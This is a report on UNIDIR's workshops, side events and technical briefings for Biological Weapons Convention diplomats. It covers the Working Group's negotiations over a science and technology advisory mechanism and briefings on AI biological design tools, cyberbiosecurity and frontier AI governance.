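# UNIDIR's workshops, side events and dialogues on the Biological Weapons Convention

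## The treaty's meetings and UNIDIR's place beside them

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its states parties, the countries bound by it, meet in Geneva to review how it works and, since 2023, to negotiate ways of strengthening it. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) holds panels, briefings and longer dialogues for the diplomats who attend those meetings. UNIDIR is not a party to the treaty and has no say in decisions made under it. Many of its events take place during the lunch break between official sittings, and several address questions for which the Convention has no standing body.

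### What the Convention bans and what it lacks

Article I forbids states parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons in any circumstances. Other articles require them to destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful purposes, not to help anyone else get them, and to take the national measures needed to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from making them. Article I does not mention use, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned, but the treaty's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, treats the Convention as effectively prohibiting that too. The unit's background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), put membership at 189 states parties, with four more states that had signed but not ratified.

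The Convention has no verification system, meaning no agreed way to gather and judge information on whether states are complying. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult it under Article V or ask the UN Security Council, where five of the treaty's parties hold a veto, to investigate under Article VI. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks stopped in 2001. States parties do have confidence-building measures, which are yearly declarations on subjects such as laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. As of September 2025, the record for a single year was 113 declarations from the 189 members.

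The BWC also has little institutional support. It relies on a small Implementation Support Unit (ISU), whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has an international organisation to carry it out. The Sixth Review Conference created the ISU in 2006 within the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The states parties fund it entirely, and in 2022 they agreed to enlarge it from three staff to four. The BWC has no standing scientific body either. UNODA's *BWC Meetings* explains that Article XII requires the Review Conferences to take new science and technology into account, but they meet only about every five years. In a video message on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention still had no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no means of verifying compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN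 chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the meetings under the name CBW Events, thinks the BWC has achieved more than its usual description as a weak treaty suggests. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie notes that biological weapons did not become widespread over the past half-century, though many commentators had feared they would, and gives the Convention much of the credit. It is hard to establish how much credit it deserves, since nobody can observe the same fifty years without the treaty. Guthrie still agrees that the treaty needs additional measures, because the science has changed so much since negotiators wrote it.

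### The calendar

The Review Conference is the treaty's most senior meeting. States parties have held nine, the most recent in November and December 2022, and the tenth is due in 2027. Between Review Conferences, they hold an annual Meeting of States Parties, with three days set aside each December from 2023 to 2026 for budgets, membership and the progress of other work.

The Ninth Review Conference added a third kind of meeting, the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. It is open to all states parties and works by consensus, so a single delegation can block a result. Its job is to recommend specific measures, possibly including legally binding ones, on seven topics:

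1. international cooperation and assistance under Article X, which concerns the peaceful uses of biology;
2. scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention;
3. confidence-building and transparency;
4. compliance and verification;
5. national implementation, the laws and controls that each state adopts at home;
6. assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, which concerns help for a state exposed to danger by a violation;
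7. organisational, institutional and financial arrangements.

The conference also asked the group for recommendations on setting up two mechanisms, one to review scientific and technological developments and advise states parties on them, and another to support international cooperation and assistance under Article X. Diplomats or experts known as Friends of the Chair did the preparatory work on individual topics, and the Chair combined their work into a single draft.

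| Session | Dates | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15–16 March 2023 | Organisational matters |
| Second | 7–18 August 2023 | Cooperation, science and technology, national implementation, the two mechanisms |
| Third | 4–8 December 2023 | Confidence-building, verification, institutional arrangements |
| Fourth | 19–23 August 2024 | Assistance and response, the two mechanisms |
| Fifth | 2–13 December 2024 | All seven topics and both mechanisms |
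| Sixth | 11–22 August 2025 | The Chair's "rolling text" of draft recommendations |
| Seventh | 8–12 December 2025 | Draft decision; no final report |
| Eighth | 9–13 February 2026 | Draft report |
| Ninth | 17–21 August 2026 | Draft report, much of it in small groups |
| Tenth | 7–11 December 2026 | Last session before the mandate expires |

The Review Conference had urged the group to finish before the end of 2025 if it could. The group did not finish in time, and the states parties added the February 2026 session by taking a week from the two they had planned for that August. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports the ISU's calculation that, by the end of the ninth session, delegations had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or in informal consultations. But even the formally agreed paragraphs, including most of those on scientific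 advice, are agreed only *ad referendum*. Delegations accept each part on the assumption that they will later accept the whole, and if the whole fails, no state has to keep to its agreement on the parts.

The annual Meetings of States Parties have offered much less to organise an event around. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that neither the 2023 nor the 2024 meeting included any substantive discussion. The 2025 meeting closed on 15 December, the first of its three scheduled days, after Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the two previous years. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), the 119 delegations present could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. The Working Group, by contrast, had spent 50 days on matters of substance before its ninth session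 began. An organiser who wants to reach BWC diplomats while they are thinking about verification or scientific advice will therefore aim for a Working Group session, and most of UNIDIR's events are held around those sessions.

This rule is not absolute. The United States held a side event on AI and verification on the day the 2025 meeting broke down into procedural discussion, and CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) notes that a US under secretary of state attended.

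### UNIDIR and its programmes

UNIDIR describes itself as an autonomous institution within the United Nations. The Secretary-General appoints its Director, Robin Geiss since April 2021, and a board of trustees oversees its work plan and budget. The board includes members from the United States, Russia and China. UNIDIR is separate from UNODA, the UN department that houses the treaty's secretariat, although the two often appear on the same programme. It is under some pressure to move closer to UNODA. In its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), UNIDIR offers greater "strategic alignment" with UNODA as part of a UN-wide efficiency drive, but insists on the autonomy laid down in its statute.

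Almost all of UNIDIR's funding is voluntary. According to its *Funding and support*, the institute received 12 million US dollars from 44 donors in 2025, plus a modest sum from the UN's regular budget. The donors included all five permanent members of the Security Council, which is useful when UNIDIR wants to host Russian and American diplomats together. UNIDIR also repeats a General Assembly appeal for unearmarked or loosely earmarked money, which suggests that a fair amount of its funding is tied to particular projects.

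UNIDIR's work on biological weapons falls mainly under its Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, which also covers nuclear and chemical weapons. James Revill heads this programme and the institute's space programme. He wrote his doctorate on the evolution of the BWC, according to UNIDIR's profile page *James Revill*. According to the Director's report, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme was responsible for UNIDIR's dialogue on the Convention during 2025.

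Since late 2025, a second UNIDIR programme, Security and Technology, has also been involved in the events. It works on AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing. The Director's report places under it both UNIDIR's research on cyberbiosecurity (the protection of biological data and equipment from digital attack) and a project called the Science and Technology Watchtower. The Watchtower, which the report calls "cross-programmatic", covers weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms, and information and communications technology. UNODA's *UNIDIR launches ‘Science and Technology Watchtower’ project* describes the launch on 27 October 2025, where the deputy head of the technology programme introduced the project. Events on biology and emerging technology that carry the Watchtower name, including the technical briefs that UNIDIR and the ISU run together, therefore cannot be credited to Revill's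 programme alone.

The European Union funds the Watchtower, a three-year project that runs to 2028, and through it the science and technology events of 2025 and 2026. It also funds a separate series, Science for Diplomats, in which the ISU takes part. It is less clear who funds the rest of UNIDIR's biological work, because the institute's public donor list does not divide contributions by subject.

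### How a side event works

A side event is a talk or panel held alongside an official meeting, with no power to decide anything. Governments, UN bodies, universities and charities can all organise one. The standard slot is 13:15 to 14:45, between the Working Group's morning session (10:00 to 13:00) and its afternoon session (15:00 to 18:00), and the organiser usually provides a light lunch. An ISU staff member handles side events, and the ISU posts each event's title, organisers, speakers, one-paragraph description and room on the session's official web page. The rooms are in the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters.

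UNIDIR's event on national implementation in August 2024 followed the usual pattern. The UNODA listing shows a welcome from Revill, followed by an overview by the UNIDIR researcher Sonia Drobysz. It then lists a diplomat from Thailand on that country's experience, a UNODA lawyer on work in Africa, and finally audience questions. People could also register to follow online. Some events are shorter, and a few run from 9:00 to 9:45, before the official day starts.

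Two events often share a slot, so a delegation with only one expert in Geneva has to choose between them. All three of UNIDIR's events in August 2026 coincided with another event. Its panel on the biotechnology industry coincided with an American and German event on AI tools, its panel on scientific advice with an American one on Article VII, and its panel on practical tools with one by the research organisation RAND.

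After the ninth session, Guthrie observed that legalistic work on wording had replaced the conceptual discussions of earlier years about what scientific advice is for or what better cooperation would achieve. Guthrie suggested that delegates might benefit from a reminder of the concepts. Side events such as lunchtime panels are among the few places left on the timetable for discussing them.

### UNIDIR's share of the programme

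The official listings give a rough measure of how much of this activity is UNIDIR's.

| Working Group session | Side events listed | UNIDIR as organiser or co-organiser |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 12 | 3 |
| December 2024 | 20 | 1 |
| February 2026 | 1 | 0 |
| August 2026 | 12 | 3 |

That makes seven events out of 45, or about one in six. UNIDIR takes part regularly, but others run most of the lunchtime events. In December 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American university centre, organised or co-organised three events, while UNIDIR had one, on options for verification. The February 2026 session had only one side event, a US panel on industry and AI listed by UNODA, so UNIDIR's absence there means little.

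Counting events by organiser also misses UNIDIR staff who speak at events run by others. UNODA lists them at three such events in December 2024: Revill at one by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the researcher María Garzón Maceda at one by Kazakhstan and another by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. By August 2026 the UNODA listing gave Garzón Maceda's affiliation as UNODA. The pool of speakers is small, and some appear at events run by different organisers. Peter Babigumira, a Ugandan public health specialist, appears on three of the twelve panels that month, including one of UNIDIR's.

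UNIDIR also often works with partners on these events. All three of its events in August 2024 had co-organisers, and it held two of its three in August 2026 jointly with the ISU. The tally leaves out UNIDIR events that were not held alongside a Working Group session, so it understates the institute's work on the Convention as a whole.

A listing also shows only what was planned. The December 2024 listing includes two events with speakers still to be confirmed and another with several prominent people marked as invited. Accounts written afterwards are better evidence, such as the one UNIDIR (2026) published on 8 September about its two joint events with the ISU in August.

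Those accounts seldom include audience size. UNIDIR publishes attendance figures for its large conferences. Its 2025 conference on AI, security and ethics drew more than 500 people in Geneva and another 6,000 online, and all its events that year drew over 20,000 participants. The September 2026 account of the two BWC panels covers the speakers' arguments and the tools they presented, but gives no attendance figure for either panel.

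## Designing a scientific advisory body for the Convention

At the first Review Conference, in 1980, Argentina proposed that the treaty's members regularly evaluate new science. In the decade before 2021, at least fourteen states submitted papers on how to do this. Meanwhile, members relied on annual meetings of experts. In 2016 the InterAcademy Partnership, the network of science academies, criticised these meetings for fixing topics five years ahead and taking too much input from non-specialists.

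UNIDIR studied the question in a joint project with the German government and the ISU. In March and April 2020, its researchers interviewed 19 people, most of whom had worked in advisory bodies elsewhere. That year it also held the 2020 Innovations Dialogue, a conference on the life sciences and disarmament. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) combined the interviews with a comparison of 20 existing bodies, a review of past proposals and a survey of governments. Alisha Anand and Giacomo Persi Paoli worked in UNIDIR's technology programme, so the institute's two programmes were already collaborating on the BWC four years before the Watchtower project.

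### Three models and their cost

The survey went to all 183 states then party to the treaty, and 42 replied: 17 from the Western Group, 18 from the Non-Aligned Movement and other states, and 7 from the Eastern European Group. Where departments of one government sent different answers, Revill and colleagues asked for a single agreed one. Of the 42, 39 rated a review mechanism "important" or "essential". Doubters argued that a mechanism made no sense while the treaty lacked verification, or that a mechanism for cooperation under Article X should come first. Replying was voluntary, so these governments may have been more supportive than those that did not reply, and the researchers did not treat the figures as statistically representative.

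The main disagreement was over size. Twenty-three states supported limited membership, with 10 to 30 experts the most popular range, while 12 wanted some form of open participation. Western states disagreed among themselves, as did non-aligned states. Earlier proposals had not followed the usual alliances either. Russia had suggested a committee of 20, and Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden a forum of 21, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom wanted a body to which every state could send experts. Sweden had also backed a proposal for an open-ended body in 2016.

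A small, stable group costs less to bring together and has time to learn what the treaty's members need, but 25 people cannot cover all the relevant biology. An open meeting draws on wider expertise and gives more countries a chance to learn from it. But governments can send whomever they like, and one interviewee warned that such meetings can start to look political.

Revill and colleagues therefore costed three models:

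| Model | Participants | Meetings each year | Estimated annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 20–30 experts nominated by states | One week, then three days | $405,090 |
| Open-ended | One or two experts from any interested state | One week | $319,030 |
| Hybrid | An open meeting of experts, then a committee of 20 | One week, then three days | $399,873 |

In the hybrid, an ISU staff member would write a factual report of the open meeting. The committee would turn this report into short briefings and, where appropriate, recommendations, and its leaders would present both to the annual Meeting of States Parties.

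All three estimates include $188,580 for one new ISU post and exclude the cost of interpretation. The open-ended model looks cheapest largely because most governments would pay for their own experts; the budget covers travel for only 20 experts, from low- and middle-income countries. The hybrid figure is probably a little high, since it includes travel for 25 people although the committee would have only 20 members. If states shared the cost in the usual proportions, many would pay less than $100 a year under any of the models, so money alone does not explain why agreement has taken so long.

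Revill and colleagues also warned that a science mechanism was unlikely to win consensus at the 2022 Review Conference unless it was part of a wider package. Sixteen of 17 non-aligned respondents thought it important for the mechanism to address international cooperation, compared with 7 of 16 in the Western Group. Leonardo Bencini of Italy, the conference's president, said it came close to setting up both a science mechanism and a cooperation mechanism, but it left the design to the Working Group. Delegations have since reordered paragraphs so that the two mechanisms mirror each other.

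### From options to a trial run

UNIDIR returned to the subject on 25 April 2024 at an online meeting held with UNODA and the Friends of the Chair. The meeting was timely because the Working Group was due to consider both mechanisms that August.

The InterAcademy Partnership carried out a trial run of an advisory body, drawing on UNIDIR's meetings. The trial had two stages and used AI in the life sciences as its test question. María Garzón Maceda spoke for UNIDIR when the partnership presented the exercise in December 2024 to 26 people in person and more than 50 online.

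A trial of this kind can help show whether scientists can produce advice that diplomats can use. It tests the politics much less well, because governments did not have to agree on what have turned out to be the hard questions, namely who would appoint the experts and whether one state could block their work.

### The hybrid model in the draft

By October 2025 the Chair had set out a full legal design in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Delegations have revised it repeatedly since, but have kept its basic structure of two standing bodies under one chairperson and two vice-chairpersons.

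The larger body would be the Science and Technology Review Group, to which every state party could nominate one expert. It would meet for four days a year, online or in person, to make a general assessment of its assigned topics. The smaller body, the Reporting Committee, would have up to 25 experts and hold two three-day meetings a year. It would study the same topics and write up findings and recommendations. For a narrow technical question, states could also set up a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including experts from outside both bodies.

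Members of the two standing bodies would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, normally for three years with one possible renewal. Some of the first members, chosen by lottery, would serve only two years so that the whole group would not leave at once. The board that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had this problem in 2009, when the OPCW's Director-General had to extend five members' terms to avoid a serious gap in expertise.

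Under the October draft, states' regular contributions would pay for committee members to participate. The draft had no such provision for the Review Group, so a poorer country might have to find a sponsor or have its expert join online. This weakens the claim that the larger body is open to everyone.

Delegations have changed who reports to whom. In the October text, the Review Group sent its assessment to the Reporting Committee, which forwarded it to the Meeting of States Parties with its own annual report. CBW Events reported that in August 2026 delegations agreed that the Review Group would report to states parties every year and that the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. The Review Group, in which every state can have an expert, now appears to be the body that formally reports to governments.

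"Consensus" means different things for the experts and for governments. The October draft required the experts to adopt reports by consensus but also to include "different and any minority views", so a scientist could record a disagreement without stopping the report. Among governments, consensus means that one state can prevent a decision. If it applied to appointments or the choice of topics, a single government could keep an expert off the committee or a subject off its agenda.

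### Whether the draft borrowed from UNIDIR

The draft closely resembles UNIDIR's hybrid, in which an open meeting also feeds a small committee. The details are less alike.

| | UNIDIR's hybrid, 2021 | Draft of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open stage | One-week meeting, including some experts from outside government | Four-day meeting, one expert per state |
| First report | Written by an ISU staff member | Adopted by the experts themselves |
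| Smaller body | 20 experts chosen by the chair of the Meeting of States Parties | Up to 25 experts appointed by the Review Conference |
| New ISU posts | One | Three |

Most of these changes give governments more control and make the body more expensive. At UNIDIR's 2021 rate, three posts would cost about $566,000 a year, more than any of its three complete packages, though the draft does not set their grade.

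Some of the draft's wording can be traced to sources other than UNIDIR. The draft would select committee members by their "publications, scientific, academic or professional activities, distinctions and international experience". Russia used the same words in its 2016 proposal, which Revill and colleagues quote in a footnote. Another phrase, on choosing members for expertise in scientific fields "relevant to the implementation of the Convention", matches the 2019 paper by Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden almost exactly. The wording may be older, since the limited model loosely follows the OPCW's board.

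UNIDIR did have a way to reach the people handling the text. Its 2021 report thanks Daniel Feakes and Alex Lampalzer for comments on earlier drafts, and UNODA (2026) lists them as secretary and deputy secretary of the Working Group, so they had read the hybrid option years before the Chair's draft appeared. But combining an open body with a small one is an obvious compromise between two camps that had been arguing since at least 2016. In its later account of its August 2026 event, UNIDIR calls the hybrid the Convention's own proposed mechanism and claims no authorship. UNIDIR's work probably made the compromise easier to see and to cost, but the Chair's draft credits no source for its structure.

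### The lunchtime event of 20 August 2026

On the fourth day of the ninth session, while a small group led by Pakistan was negotiating the science mechanism, UNIDIR and the ISU held a panel on what other advisory bodies could teach it. UNIDIR's *Designing a science and technology advisory mechanism for the BWC* (2026) announced four speakers, with Revill as moderator:

- Andrea Leisewitz of Universidad San Sebastián, whom UNODA lists as representing the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board;
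- Madeleine Hamel of the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research;
- Anne-Sophie Stevance of the International Science Council;
- Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of BioResilience, North Macedonia.

UNODA's listing leaves out Gjorgjinski. The account UNIDIR published in September does not attribute remarks to individual speakers, so it does not show whether he took part.

Much of the discussion of membership concerned the OPCW's board. Its 25 members serve in a personal capacity, their terms rotate, and regions and genders are balanced informally. Speakers thought this helped keep the board independent and legitimate. But Revill and colleagues cite doctoral research by Katie Smallwood, who found that some members had kept or developed very close relationships with their national delegations. The OPCW's Director-General picks members from states' nominations and can balance the list without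 a written quota. The BWC has nobody in that position, which makes an informal arrangement harder to copy.

The same gap affects the choice of topics, one of the panel's three announced themes. The OPCW's Director-General usually puts specific questions to the board, and the board can also suggest subjects. In 2021 Revill and colleagues considered possible substitutes for the Director-General under the BWC, including the annual meeting, the Review Conference, an intermediary body and the experts themselves. They also described how the European Union's science advisers first write a scoping paper to check that scientists can answer the question. Under the October draft, the Review Conference or a special conference would set broad themes, the annual meeting could assign specific topics within them, and the experts could make proposals.

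Speakers said that openly recording dissent in a final report is legitimate and often more useful than insisting on a common view. This is consistent with the draft's rule on minority views and with the 2021 survey, in which 24 of 40 states supported including such views and only 16 wanted voting procedures.

One lesson from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board was that advice has an effect only once someone has translated it for diplomats. Speakers recommended short briefs and informal briefings that bring scientists and diplomats together. Delegations had struggled with this in February, when some wanted "substantive" reports and others "factual" ones, without clearly defining either, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). Guthrie thought many delegates assumed that advice moves directly from question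 to answer to policy. In practice, the wording of a question can shape the answer, and experts may know something important that nobody thought to ask about. Guthrie feared that fixing the reporting rules too tightly now would produce less useful reports later.

Speakers also agreed that the mechanism should be strictly advisory. This was easy to agree on because the October draft already ruled out any power to decide policy.

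### What states settled in August and what they left open

At the ninth session, delegations agreed on much of the science text, including the reporting schedule, the paragraph on the topics the Review Group would discuss, the paragraph on creating working groups for a specific period, and most of the text on the leadership. They also agreed on three paragraphs about the Reporting Committee's composition, but left the words "by consensus" to be negotiated separately.

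One of the three deals with members who leave early. States parties would meet informally, perhaps online, to choose a replacement. Iran asked what "informally" meant, and Pakistan explained that the aim was to avoid the cost of a formal meeting.

The exchange also exposed a disagreement about whether committee members had to come from the Review Group. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning's meeting, the United States asked to limit replacements to members of the Review Group, and Russia replied that the list of candidates could include outside experts. The American delegate withdrew the amendment but said the US would need to look again at other parts of the text, because it had understood that the candidates came from the Review Group. The October draft supports both readings, since its opening decision draws the committee from the Review Group but its detailed rules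 refer only to people nominated by states.

The dispute over consensus was so serious that the Chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, set it aside on the first day, along with the role of the annual Meeting of States Parties. On the last afternoon, Pakistan offered compromise wording for a main paragraph of the decision. Russia wanted the whole paragraph in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, because it saw the paragraph as tied to the principle of consensus. Germany wanted brackets around "by consensus". Russia then asked to return to the Chair's earlier text, and Pakistan withdrew the compromise.

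Consensus protects states that expect to be outnumbered, and the Working Group itself decides by consensus, but the rule can also block decisions. One respondent to UNIDIR's 2021 survey wrote that the selection of topics "must not be subject to 'veto'". Under the October draft, the annual meeting would appoint the mechanism's leaders and manage its budget, yet in 2025 that meeting could not agree on its own programme of work. The draft limits the effect of a deadlock by keeping the old leaders in office until states appoint new ones. Leaving more to the Review Conference would avoid the annual meeting's problems, but states might then wait five years for a decision.

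Delegations split differently over geographic and gender representation. Many wanted the text to require fair representation on both counts. The United States had wanted to remove such references, and on 18 August it was the only delegation not to join a consensus on the wording. Three days later Pakistan presented new language but did not ask delegations to adopt it. The United Nations transcript of the closing meeting records the objections. Spain said that "gender balance" was already a concession and that it would not dilute the wording further. Panama argued that regions have different vulnerabilities, and Uganda's delegate said he would be shocked if experts discussed his country's outbreaks without anyone from there. Cuba and Togo also wanted more balanced wording.

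Revill and colleagues cite research on World Health Organization committees that found very technical fields may have only a few experts worldwide, and that putting geography first can mean missing the knowledge a committee needs. This is a practical argument for some flexibility, but it is a stronger reason to avoid rigid quotas than to drop geographic balance as an aim, particularly when the experts are supposed to advise on disease risks around the world.

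Delegations had also not decided what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest, or whether the state that nominated the expert should share the blame. Some feared that declarations of interest would be ineffective without penalties. Guthrie, who has made such declarations on other advisory committees, thinks the risk to an expert's reputation and future funding is enough to make people take them seriously.

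One plan that gained support in February would have the mechanism's chair compile a list of committee members for the Review Conference to approve as a package. But the chair would have to be in place before the conference that creates the mechanism. Guthrie saw a strong case for a one-off arrangement. In August the group's Chair also said that the group might need to find ways for some of the 2027 conference's decisions to take effect immediately, because otherwise they could be delayed until the next conference, in 2032.

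These questions went to the Working Group's last session, on 7–11 December 2026. Bencini, who was leaving Geneva, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". According to CBW Events, some individual delegates had begun to wonder whether a different forum might do more to control biological weapons. Guthrie thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice because its remit would cover investigations of alleged use and the scientific advice to support them. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so its members would not have to balance a science mechanism against one for cooperation.

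The Working Group can only make recommendations, so even complete agreement in December could not create the advisory body. That decision is up to the Review Conference in 2027, or a special conference if states ask for one sooner.

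## Briefings on AI, biotechnology and practical tools

Until governments create that body, their diplomats rely on informal events to keep up with the science. Many start with little background. Several people and organisations taught delegates how scientific advice works before the 2022 Review Conference, but CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by February 2026, after three years of routine changes of posting, perhaps only a handful of those delegates were still taking part.

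UNIDIR and the ISU started their series of technical briefs in November 2025. UNIDIR says the briefs are meant to bring scientists and diplomats together, support the Friends of the Chair on science and technology, and turn technical trends into policy options. The briefs are intended for the Working Group and, if states set it up, the advisory mechanism.

### How the briefs work

UNIDIR and the ISU held three online briefings at lunchtime in Geneva, each shortly before a Working Group session. The briefing on biological design tools took place 12 days before the seventh session, and the one on cyberbiosecurity four days before it. The seventh session opened on 8 December 2025, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The briefing on frontier AI came four days before the eighth session, in February 2026. The online format let experts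 join from their capitals, and the timing meant diplomats would have the material fresh in their minds. But four days gives a government very little time to change its position. CBW Events notes that on the third day of the February session, France was still waiting for instructions on paragraphs that a small group had been revising all week.

The format largely follows the terms of the EU's grant for the Watchtower project. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/529* (Council of the European Union, 2025) provides 1,671,615 euros and sets out plans for up to two online briefings, one research paper and one larger dialogue a year for each area of disarmament the project covers. UNIDIR records the presentations but leaves out the questions and answers so that participants can speak more openly. The public can therefore find out what the speakers advised, but not how governments reacted.

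The project also has expert networks, which help UNIDIR choose topics and review its research. Jonathan Forman and Una Jakob co-chair the network on chemical and biological weapons, which UNIDIR planned to launch in January 2026 (UNIDIR, 2026).

### AI-driven biological design tools

The session on 26 November 2025 was about AI tools for designing molecules and engineering organisms. A researcher might use one to propose a protein for a new vaccine, but the same capability could help someone make a weapon. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) lists four speakers: Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank; Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe; Geoffrey Otim, founder of SynBio Africa; and Yensi Flores Bueso of University College Cork.

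The Convention's ban already covers weapons designed with AI because it follows the general purpose criterion. CBW Events explains this as a ban on everything relevant to the treaty unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and quantities. The ban therefore includes pathogens nobody has discovered yet. The policy question was what states could do about AI tools, which have many legitimate uses and which the Convention has no agreed way of overseeing.

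UNIDIR's *Panelists’ Recommendations*, published in January 2026, contains written proposals from each of Nelson, Otim and Zakaria. Nelson wanted states to decide in advance that the advisory mechanism's first broad theme would be AI and the life sciences. The mechanism should not spend its first year deciding what to study, Nelson argued, because AI models change within weeks and diplomatic cycles take years. A theme that broad would also let the experts pick narrower topics as the models change. But in February delegations could not agree whether to specify that the Review Conference must choose the themes by consensus.

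Nelson also proposed a digital verification exercise, in which states would test whether AI could find simulated violations in public information and trade data. This would be much easier to organise than the physical exercises, such as mock inspections, that states have usually used to try out verification ideas. But success at finding planted violations would not show how many innocent laboratories the same system would flag in real data.

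Nelson also suggested counting cloud computing and secure access to AI models as "equipment" that states can share under Article X. Scientists in poorer countries would get computing power without anyone shipping hardware or releasing the files needed to run a sensitive model. The provider could also cut off access, which is good for security but may not appeal to importing countries. Some of them want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, a dispute that CBW Events describes as decades old.

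Finally, Nelson proposed extending codes of conduct from laboratory scientists to people working in AI and computational biology. The draft text on codes welcomed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentions them, Iran wanted only to "take note" of them, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". If delegations cannot agree on a sentence about the existing guidelines, they will probably also struggle to agree on new ones for software engineers.

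Otim's proposal, the most ambitious, called for a common safety framework for AI design tools, covering safety filters, risk-based access levels, "red zones", developers' responsibilities and audits. The framework would also have to give countries in the Global South access to safeguarded tools. Governments would need to agree on where the red zones lie, and then get private developers to respect them. Under Zakaria's more modest proposal, the advisory mechanism would share its findings promptly so that states could request help with weaknesses in their own laws and controls. This fits easily into the existing draft and gives non-aligned states a practical reason to want a science mechanism.

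### Cyberbiosecurity

The session on 4 December opened with *Cyberbiosecurity*, a paper by UNIDIR researchers Mazeaud and Kastelic (2025). They define cyberbiosecurity as practices for dealing with digital threats to biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety here concerns accidents, such as a software fault that puts sensitive genetic data online, while biosecurity concerns deliberate acts, such as breaking into a laboratory's computers. Some intruders change how a system works. Others only collect information, but this can prepare the way for later interference.

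Mazeaud and Kastelic point out that biologists now rely on large genetic datasets, automated equipment and "cloud labs", where researchers run experiments remotely. The number of laboratories handling dangerous pathogens is also growing. They cite an estimate of 51 at the highest safety level, with 18 more reportedly under way or planned. An attack on such a facility could expose sensitive information, interrupt the supply of medicines or damage public trust in them. They conclude that international security bodies, as well as IT departments, should address the problem.

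They find that those bodies have only partly addressed it. UN groups on cybersecurity have discussed hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and governments have agreed 11 voluntary norms for their behaviour online, but the norms do not necessarily cover medical or agricultural settings. They find only brief references to it in BWC documents, including papers from Canada, Russia and the European Union.

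A database run by UNIDIR and VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, listed some kind of cyberbiosecurity measure for 20 of the 187 states then party to the Convention. This figure is only a rough guide because it counts different kinds of measure. France requires specific data protection to prevent the loss or theft of microorganisms and toxins, whereas Argentina has a general cybersecurity committee whose measures may apply to laboratories.

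Mazeaud and Kastelic make a good case that neither of the two relevant groups of experts has properly addressed the subject. They are less persuasive about the size of the danger. The real incidents they mention are mainly attacks on health care and pharmaceutical research during the COVID-19 pandemic, and their most serious cases involving biological facilities are hypothetical. They make the suitably modest recommendation that the Working Group discuss the subject and that states exchange good practice.

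According to UNIDIR's *Cyberbiosecurity* (2025), Mazeaud, by then at UNODA, spoke alongside Zia Ashraf of Government College University in Faisalabad, Julius Trajano of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, and Ryan Teo, a doctoral student at the University of Birmingham. Ashraf, Trajano and Teo wrote recommendations, which UNIDIR published as *Panelists Recommendations* (2026).

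Trajano focused on training, proposing regional centres of excellence to teach practitioners in the Global South to protect genetic data and automated laboratories. Trajano also suggested that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could work with UN agencies on technical help, and wanted cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists to write standards together.

Teo proposed that states consider screening orders for synthetic DNA and promote voluntary standards for DNA suppliers and cloud labs. Teo's text refers to pathogens and toxins "listed under the Convention", but the Convention has no such list, because it bans weapons by purpose. National authorities or companies would therefore have to decide which sequences to screen for.

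Ashraf wanted the draft to require the science mechanism to assess cyberbiosecurity regularly, and Nelson had also proposed specific changes to the mechanism. The EU decision that funds the Watchtower requires UNIDIR to take particular care not to interfere with negotiations on science review bodies. UNIDIR is probably complying, because the recommendations appear under the speakers' own names and no delegation has to adopt them, but publishing proposed amendments to a text under negotiation comes close to interfering.

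### Frontier AI

The session on 5 February 2026 covered how governments could manage the risks of frontier AI without holding back peaceful research. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, not software built specifically for biology. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the participants as Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU AI Office, Brian Tse of the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. An earlier announcement listed only the first three.

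UNIDIR's page for the session describes a "problem–pathway format", in which speakers would pair concrete challenges for the Convention with practical responses. The page links to a recording but does not summarise the speakers' recommendations.

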